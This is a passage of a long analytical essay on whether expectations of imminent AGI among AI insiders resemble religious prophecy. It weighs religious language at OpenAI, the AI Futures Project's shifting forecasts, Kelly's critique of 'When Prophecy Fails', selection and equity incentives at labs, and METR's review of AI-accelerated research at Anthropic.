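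Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that the framework is highly polemical and ignores the many strands of AI's history that do not fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to grouping the investor Marc Andreessen with people worried about AI safety. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to matter as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. The objection is a good one, because someone who expects something like the internet isn't predicting the end of the world, even if they invest in the same companies and move in the same social circles as people who are.

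There is better evidence that people who expect AGI form a community than that they share a single doctrine. Brennan describes Bay Area parties at which half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction. Many of them know one another, work for rival organisations and treat disagreement about AI as a moral failing. Brennan compares Andreessen's camp and the safety advocates to Lutherans who most dislike a different kind of Lutheran.

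Torres left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later became what they call an "ardent apostate". That history gives Torres unusual knowledge of the movement and may also make its religious side stand out to them. Insiders also use the comparison against each other. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in 2026, Andreessen said people who warn of extinction were running an "apocalypse cult".

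### Religious feeling inside OpenAI

Journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a frontier lab, drawing on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025). Hao said in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* (Bellan, 2025) that some interviewees' voices shook with the strength of their belief in AGI. She told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission, but that OpenAI went further because Altman used a "quasi-religious sense of purpose" to keep employees aligned.

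The best-known examples involve Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He led the chant of "Feel the AGI!" and, in 2023, told colleagues that the company would build a bunker before releasing AGI. An extract on Slashdot quotes a researcher who said that Sutskever and others believed AGI would bring about a rapture, "Literally, a rapture". In some Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment when believers rise to heaven.

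However, "rapture" was the researcher's word, and Sutskever's stated reason for the bunker was political. He thought governments would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. Despite his intense sense of mission, he was also losing confidence by mid-2023, according to Hao's sources, that OpenAI could keep up the technical progress needed to reach AGI.

Hao divides what she calls the "AGI religion" into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she says that both groups conclude they must control the technology themselves, and that the conviction that AGI is coming soon is "purely based on belief". That last claim goes beyond her evidence. Interviews can show how strongly people feel, but OpenAI's staff also had scaling laws and their own test results to reason from, and people can be fervent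 about conclusions they reached from data. Hao is more cautious about Altman, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that it is really hard to work out what he believes.

### What AI workers mean by "building God"

Some people in AI use religious language in earnest, according to a May 2026 account by Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, which New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes at length. Metz reported on AGI House, a shared house in San Francisco whose earliest gatherings attracted many founders and important researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its co-founder, Jeremy Nixon, compared AI to the Second Coming and told Metz that his generation of scientists had grown up on books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and saw AI as a more real and more powerful alternative to religion. Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tracks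 the performance of AI models, said people talk matter-of-factly of building a "machine God" and are not joking.

An essay in The Free Press describes "building God" as a running joke at Bay Area parties. Its author, who moves in those circles, says nobody there thinks they are making anything supernatural. They use the phrase as shorthand for systems that might one day improve themselves until they seem to know everything or be able to do anything. AI workers are less religious than other Americans, and most find their days full enough without a substitute faith. The author adds that the work brings people close to old religious questions about what humans are and what comes after them.

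The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone can say "machine God" seriously and mean only a very powerful machine. Nixon says that AI will "practically speaking" achieve what religions claim for their gods, such as curing disease, which is a claim about what the technology will do. Neither Metz nor the essay's author counted how many people talk this way, and guests at a house named after AGI probably talk about it more than most engineers do.

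Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI is about creating God, and that as an atheist he does not believe in it. Atheism is a reason to doubt AGI only if AGI has to be godlike, and not if the term means a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Religious talk about AI among the public is a separate matter from what AI researchers believe. For *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) collected 2,051 texts from Reddit and found people describing AI as a god, a saviour or the Antichrist. They searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "AI god", so their collection cannot show how common such views are. The people who wrote the posts were also not necessarily building AI.

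### The comparison with conspiracy theories

In October 2025 Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. *The AGI Phenomenon*, by samuel2, summarises an argument that AGI has become an obsession although scientists do not agree that it is feasible, and that the idea persists for psychological and social reasons like those that sustain conspiracy theories. Heaven's comparison is about why people keep believing in AGI, while Geraci compares what believers hope for and Hao describes how they feel.

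A conspiracy theory usually involves powerful people hiding the truth, whereas AI companies announce their plans to build AGI and use them to sell shares. The resemblance has to be in how believers respond to disappointment. A conspiracy theorist can take missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, and a believer in AGI can treat every missed date as a short delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, has moved his dates both later and earlier, so his forecast does respond to something, but a person can revise a date many times without doubting that the event will come.

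## Whether belief in AGI behaves like a religious prophecy

Many past predictions that the world was about to end or change completely have failed, which can make predictions of imminent AGI seem wrong too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists technological catastrophes that never came, including nuclear war, overpopulation and toxic pollution, and presents AI as today's version. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a long-standing member recalls that their parents grew up with warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. The parents responded "Yep. This again." to each later scare, such as the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012.

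### The argument from resemblance

The argument is that belief in AGI resembles millenarian faith, because both expect an imminent and total transformation. On this view, millenarian beliefs come from hope, fear and the company of other believers, and they have always turned out to be false, so AGI is probably not coming soon.

Concluding that AGI isn't coming because belief in it resembles religious prophecy is the genetic fallacy, since it draws a conclusion about machines from premises about people. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends on such things as how far reinforcement learning can go and how many chips companies can buy. Similarly, if a doctor fears a pandemic mainly because of a childhood illness, that is a poor reason for the fear, but it doesn't change how fast the virus will spread.

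The argument is partly right, since a long run of failed predictions is a good reason to start out doubting the next one. How much to doubt it depends on which earlier predictions we compare it with. If we group AGI forecasts with Mayan calendar prophecies, they look hopeless. But they also resemble engineers' forecasts that extend a measured trend, and some of those have come true. Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves separate evaluation. A list of past extinction predictions can also only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. That point helps only people who predict extinction, since people would still be around to record a peaceful arrival of AGI.

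A better argument is about how far to trust the believers. If a group of engineers were 90% likely to announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, outsiders should ignore the announcement. If they were 90% likely to announce it when AGI was near but only 30% likely when it was not, the announcement should triple the odds that AGI is near. Someone who had put the chance at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should then raise it to about 43% (odds of 3 to 4).

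Religious language and a sense of mission matter only if they stop people from responding to evidence. One test is whether believers revise their forecasts in both directions, and why.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, has left an unusually full record of its forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have forecast over several years. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of existing. Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

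Kokotajlo's median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by December 2022. Lifland, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a top-ranked superforecaster, had a median of 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates. The table shows what happened after the scenario came out.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main evidence they cited |
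|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Gaps between benchmark scores and real work; the project's own forecasting models |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, errors in those models and signs that AI slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; a new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; stronger coding agents |
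| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all authors | Same | METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic |

The January 2026 move to later dates drew headlines about a delayed doomsday. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, had already reacted that way to Kokotajlo's earlier comments. Some of the apparent delay came from comparing different statistics, since 2027 was the scenario's most likely single year and the new figures were medians or model outputs. Someone can give 2027 a higher chance than any other year and still think AGI will probably come later. Kokotajlo's median still moved later by about two and a half years in nine months, which is a large change.

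Three months later the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also relaxed his standard for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He had thought this would require an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him and he lowered the task length to one year. This second change is a judgement and is harder for outsiders to check than the doubling time.

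The dates barely changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on companies' revenue.

The sharpest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without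 AI, will probably exist in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations, which leave out further speed-up from automation, mostly gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why the old model had been wrong.

### Honest updating or a postponed prophecy

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI has moved in both directions, unlike a prophecy that is always postponed. It moved about four decades earlier, then more than three years later, then earlier again. He and Lifland also moved their dates later in 2025, though this was embarrassing because their scenario had made them famous. They then graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

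The evidence behind the November move also came from people who had not expected it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But because of Anthropic's redactions, the authors relied on METR's judgement as well as on data.

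Some evidence also supports the comparison to religious prophecy. The group lists beliefs that it has held unchanged since April 2025, including that AGI "will eventually be built and might be built soon". Its members have revised when they expect AGI without giving up either belief. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. The interviews took place after the setbacks of 2025 and found them undeterred. But someone who fears AGI within ten years has little reason to relax on hearing that it won't come within two.

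Forecasters also seem to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the dates of well-known forecasters. In 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei and others moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The article points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move earlier next month, they already have a reason to move now.

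Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November, arguing that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the same acceleration. This is almost the opposite of accusing believers of blind faith, because Mowshowitz thinks they gave the labs' statements too little weight.

The group's members may have changed their forecasts together because they saw the same news or because they influenced one another, and their record shows some of each. In July 2022 Lifland shortened his timeline by ten years because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In mid-2024 he shortened it by another three, and recalls that this was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have had good arguments, but outsiders can't check conversations as they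 can benchmark results.

Overall, the record counts against the claim that these forecasters would expect AGI by a given date whatever happened. Their dates moved by years within months, so any single date deserves little weight. The record doesn't show how they would respond to a clear failure, because no deadline they were confident about has passed.

The LessWrong post was written partly to prepare for a failed prediction. Its author asked the AI risk community to reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in mid-2025, and predicted that people would instead say AGI was still "just around the corner". One commenter objected that most people with short timelines expected AGI in about 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would prove little. That objection was fair in 2025, but it is much weaker now for the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who all expect AI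 to surpass human researchers in 2027.

### "When Prophecy Fails" and the case against it

The idea that believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing harder owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue them by flying saucer. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers, to see what would happen when the flood did not come. The psychologists predicted that people who had sacrificed a lot for the belief and supported one another would keep it and try harder to win converts.

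By their account, that is what happened. The group had done little recruiting before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced that her followers had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood, and members who had avoided reporters began calling them. Festinger explained this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. He argued that winning converts eases the discomfort by making the belief seem true after all. The three psychologists applied the theory to older religious movements and suggested it could explain the rise of Christianity.

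Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box, and concluded that this account is largely false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Its members wrote to magazines, planned a book and lectured visiting teenagers, and Martin believed aliens had ordered her to spread the news.

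Kelly's clearest example is the book's account of two visits. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who had come to the door. The psychologists presented this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the aliens had missed a first appointment, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists cited this as evidence of energetic recruiting.

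The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned to say that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

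The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly adds that researchers later studied a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group after failed predictions and did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's team had described. The Baha'i group lost members and conviction. Reviews that found religious groups usually survive such failures relied heavily on groups that had survived long enough to be studied.

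SocraticGadfly (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older research. A comment on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that Festinger's team behaved as the theory says believers do, by making a bold prediction, seeing it fail and campaigning for the theory anyway. But if Kelly is right that the team knew their account was false, they were misleading readers, not clinging to a sincere belief. The comment also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky based an essay about group beliefs on the book, so the AI risk community has relied on it too.

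Some groups do survive a failed prophecy. The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several, though studies found that the failures hurt their recruiting. Kelly's evidence concerns one case and doesn't refute cognitive dissonance as a general theory. But critics can no longer use Martin's group to predict that people who expect AGI will become more fervent if 2027 passes without it. In 2025, when progress looked disappointing, Kokotajlo and Lifland became less confident of early dates.

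Kelly's evidence does include a case of a believer reinterpreting a prophecy. After the flood failed to come, Martin's follower Charles Laughead suggested, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." A 1985 study, as summarised by The Journalist's Resource, concluded that a group may not see a prophecy's failure in the physical world as a failure. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to loosen the definition of AGI and then declare that it has arrived. Executives did declare its arrival in 2026, but their systems had improved a great deal, so the comparison fits only if they would have done so without that improvement.

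### Which sceptics would change their minds

Sceptics can also hold a belief that no result would change. Marcus has made some of the most clearly testable predictions among the critics. His ten-point list has a deadline at the end of 2027, and he wrote that AGI is "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he repeated his 2025 verdict that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". Neither deadline has passed, so the fact that he hasn't changed his mind isn't evidence of dogmatism.

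Marcus was less even-handed about Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo moved his AGI dates later, Marcus welcomed him as "now with me" in doubting that AGI would come this decade. If that counted in Marcus's favour, Kokotajlo's November 2026 shift to earlier dates should count against Marcus. Both sides would do better to look at the evidence behind each shift.

Others have changed their views. Karpathy reversed his opinion of coding agents within months, although he had not named a test in advance. METR's staff published a speed-up they had not expected. Kapoor and Narayanan now put self-improving AI first on their research agenda, but they still forecast slow effects on society. A rapid change in medicine or law would refute that forecast. Hanna and Bender's objection to AGI is political, and no such result could refute it.

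### Claims too vague to fail

Nobody can disprove the claim that AGI "might" come soon. Anthropic made a more specific prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Greenblatt still had to work out what would count as success or failure. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and wished Anthropic had also predicted earlier milestones. Early 2027 is only weeks away, so the prediction can soon be tested.

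The title *AI 2027* caused a similar problem. In a discussion of *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's post on LessWrong, a reply from the scenario's side said "we actually all agree" that timelines are longer than 2027, which would have surprised anyone who knew only the title. The November forecast is clearer, but its exception for a deliberate slowdown could excuse a miss unless it defines how large a slowdown would count. The LessWrong post about 2028 described another possible excuse, that the scenario's fame changed what happened.

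Sceptics' claims can be just as vague. There is no agreed test for the claim that "machines will never truly understand", and even Marcus's list includes an "Oscar-calibre" screenplay, which would have to be assessed by a judge both sides accept.

Probabilities show how much a result should count. Suppose a believer gives a 60% chance that AI will replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it happens, the believer will have given it 12 times as much probability as the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given this result 95% and the believer 40%, a ratio of about 2.4. The believer should therefore lose some credibility if AI hasn't replaced the researchers by then, but much less than the sceptic would lose if it had.

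## How selection, money, experience and community shape belief at AI companies

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts, so anyone can see when its members changed their minds and what evidence they cited. Most people at the frontier labs publish no forecasts, so an outsider has to ask why they expect AGI soon before deciding how much weight to give that belief. Some staff probably held it before they applied. Others may have absorbed it from colleagues, been swayed by owning shares whose value depends on it, or watched an unreleased model do something the public hasn't seen.

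### Who joins a lab

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, suggested that career choices may explain why company leaders and professors see AGI so differently (Barfield, March 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Someone "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are", he said, is "more likely to go and work at one of the companies" that are spending heavily on them.

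This selection effect can create a large gap in belief between two groups even if nobody in either has learned anything. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 give AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and 800 give it 10%. The labs hire 30% of the first group and 5% of the second.

| Chance given to AGI within ten years | All researchers | Hired by labs | Not hired |
|---|---|---|---|
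| 60% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 10% | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Average | 20% | 40% | about 18% |

In this example, lab staff are more than twice as confident as everyone else, although nobody has seen a new model or changed their mind. A journalist who polled both groups might still conclude that the lab staff know something others don't. Selection explains why the optimists are concentrated at the labs, but the table doesn't show whether they are right. The 200 optimists may have understood the evidence on scaling better than their colleagues, or they may have been too influenced by science fiction.

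Selection is clearest among the founders, who believed AGI was possible before there was a lab to work in. Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI's founders made AGI their stated goal, so people who thought it absurd had little reason to apply.

Surveys don't suggest that industry as a whole attracts believers. Field's industry and academic groups differed only slightly. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers in the London survey were in the group most worried about existential risk, and that this share was about the same in companies and universities. But most companies that employ AI researchers don't ask applicants to help build AGI, so these surveys can't rule out strong selection at the few that do.

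Two comparisons could separate selection from learning. One is to ask people for a forecast before they join a lab and again a year later. If selection explains everything, their answers should hardly change. The other is to track a lab's average belief as it grows. If the labs in the example hired 10% of the people they had left out, selection alone would lower their average belief from 40% to about 29%, because most of the new recruits would be doubters. If early access to models persuades people, the average should hold steady or rise despite the wider hiring. No lab has published either comparison.

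People who leave also change the average view within a company. Researchers may leave because they decide the work is pointless or too dangerous. Those who remain tend to believe both that powerful AI is coming and that their employer should build it.

### Whether money explains the belief

Lab staff usually receive part of their pay as shares in the company, which become theirs after they have worked there for a set time. The shares gain value when investors expect AGI. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thinks the companies' warnings about AI serve the same purpose. A chief executive who calls a product too dangerous for anyone else to handle is also telling customers to depend on the company.

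Money can shape an industry's beliefs even if everyone in it is honest. Investors give more to founders who promise more. A founder who says AGI may take 50 years raises less, hires fewer people and trains smaller models. After several rounds of fundraising, most of the surviving companies belong to founders who expected AGI sooner.

Kersting's argument is hard to test with public statements because boasts and warnings fit it equally well. A statement or decision that requires the speaker to give something up would be more useful evidence, and several insiders made one in autumn 2026.

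Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic caused the public alarm in September, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and its staff receive no shares until they have been there for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Other researchers had resigned over safety, but after years of work, when they presumably already had their shares. Coxon still owned OpenAI equity when he accused that company too of gambling with people's lives.

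Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, had more to lose because he stayed. The day after Coxon's announcement, he wrote that Coxon was correct. He said Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and his statement seemed unlikely to help the sale. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Robinson's complaint was about how the company works, so it is weaker evidence of when insiders expect AGI than Coxon's and Hubinger's statements.

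Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard "the same people express fear privately", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If talk of powerful AI were mainly a sales pitch, they should sound less convinced in private than in front of reporters. Nobody can check his memory of these conversations, but Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with his main point that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone.

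These cases make it hard to argue that the insiders are all pretending. They are weaker evidence against a subtler effect, in which someone with valuable shares slightly overrates each new result without noticing. Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson are also three people out of thousands, and the public would not have heard from anyone whom money kept quiet.

Companies can also have reasons to play down their progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the same document, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR worked from the private figures and found that one of Anthropic's main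 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A company trying to excite investors would have rounded 1.97 up. Anthropic also had a reason to round down, because its safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. None of this proves a motive, but it does mean that dismissing a company's claim as self-interested is a poor argument unless the critic can say in advance which claim the company's incentives favor.

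### What insiders see, and METR's partial check

The best reason to listen to lab staff is that they use models months before anyone else. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because the evidence is confidential. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, records of how efficiently it trains its models, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR's staff had not expected the twofold speed-up they later reported. The same people changed their minds after seeing the data, so selection can't explain the change.

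Part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

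Those three models are important to the argument over first-hand experience. Zvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single large jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An outsider and an insider could therefore have reasoned equally carefully in October and still disagreed, because the insider knew about more models.

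The estimate also depends on how many data points are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. METR saw no serious obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

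Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages, so the public cannot repeat the analysis. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

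Readers of the public report therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it is not fully independent of the companies, which give it free access to their models. Anthropic staff also collected the data METR saw and turned down a few of its requests.

First-hand experience looks much less reliable when it is a person's impression of their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. In March, 130 employees had given a median estimate of four times for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was lower. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because people put little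 effort into their answers and because making individual employees faster doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

The figures of 12 and two could both be right. Suppose a better model takes 100 days to build. AI makes 55 days of that work 12 times as fast, but researchers spend the other 45 days waiting for training runs and experiments, which take as long as before. The project now takes about 50 days, so the company moves twice as fast while its staff feel 12 times as fast. Staff who assumed the whole field was speeding up as much as their own work would expect AGI far too soon.

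Some of the impression may be wrong. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts that the programmers who misjudged AI's help in METR's 2025 trial had been wrong beforehand too, when they predicted that it would speed them up by 24%. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, told IBM that the study couldn't yet explain the error. METR (2026) raised the same problem in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It found that the survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small, its framing was poor, and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

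### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all end up with the same opinion on very little evidence, a process they called an information cascade. It only happens when people form opinions one after another and hear each other's conclusions but not their reasons.

In a hypothetical case, researchers announce in turn whether AGI will come soon or much later. The two answers start out equally likely. Each researcher has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own piece.

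1. The first researcher's evidence points to "soon", so she says "soon". Evidence that is right two-thirds of the time is twice as likely to point to "soon" if AGI really is near, which makes the odds 2 to 1.
2. The second researcher's evidence also points to "soon", and he says so. The odds are now 4 to 1.
3. The third researcher's evidence points to "later", which halves the odds to 2 to 1. They still favour "soon", so she says "soon" too.

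If the first two researchers say AGI is coming soon, and the third defers to them whatever her own evidence shows, everyone after her is in the same position. Even the hundredth researcher will say "soon" regardless of their own evidence. Outsiders hear 100 experts agree, but that agreement reflects the evidence of only two people.

A cascade can easily settle on the wrong answer. If AGI is far off, the first two researchers both have misleading evidence one time in nine, and both have good evidence four times in nine. Otherwise their evidence cancels out and the next two researchers start again. So the group ends up wrong one time in five, however large it is. If the 100 researchers pooled their evidence instead, the majority would almost always be right.

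Cascades also break easily. Suppose someone publishes a test result that points to "later" and is as informative as one researcher's private evidence. The public odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next researcher whose own evidence points to "later" is now at even odds and says "later", so private evidence again affects what researchers say. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions as new measurements appeared, so it doesn't look stuck in a cascade.

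A cascade is more likely outside a lab, where people hear what staff believe but can't see why, than inside, where colleagues can look at the same results and argue about them. After METR's report on Anthropic, for example, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates within days without seeing most of the evidence. If hundreds of commentators now expect AGI sooner because METR does, their agreement adds little evidence beyond METR's assessment.

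At least some people in this circle also don't simply defer to whoever is best informed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly doubted Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, although he too expected rapid progress. He thought that by then AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a human engineer a full day.

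### The AI safety community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues study how people in the AI safety community come to share assumptions. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The study examines how the community forms its own through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk underlie all of them.

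For example, a student might read on a forum that AGI may be close. A career adviser might then suggest a job in AI safety, where forecasts of early AGI make the work feel urgent, and a prize might reward research that assumes the danger is real. Some of these people then move to companies, universities and government. By the time a new member studies the evidence closely, most of their friends may already accept the conclusion. 80,000 Hours is a well-known career adviser of this kind, and its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, also writes about AI timelines.

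O'Donovan and colleagues cite the study to support their complaint that AI safety has put speculative long-term dangers ahead of immediate ones. But describing a community does not show that its conclusions are wrong. Physics also recruits through its own teachers, journals and prizes, and its students learn the conclusions long before they see the experiments. It matters more whether members can gain respect by disagreeing. Greenblatt's case suggests they can disagree about dates. It is less clear that someone could build a career in the field by arguing that AGI isn't worth worrying about, since few people who believe that would want such a career.

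Shared assumptions also can't explain the whole difference between insiders and outsiders. METR's staff belong to much the same social world as the people Ahmed and her colleagues studied, but they were still surprised by the figures Anthropic showed them.

### How promises become requirements

In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, scholars of science and technology in the Netherlands, offered another explanation of how an expectation can gain force without anyone having to be persuaded.

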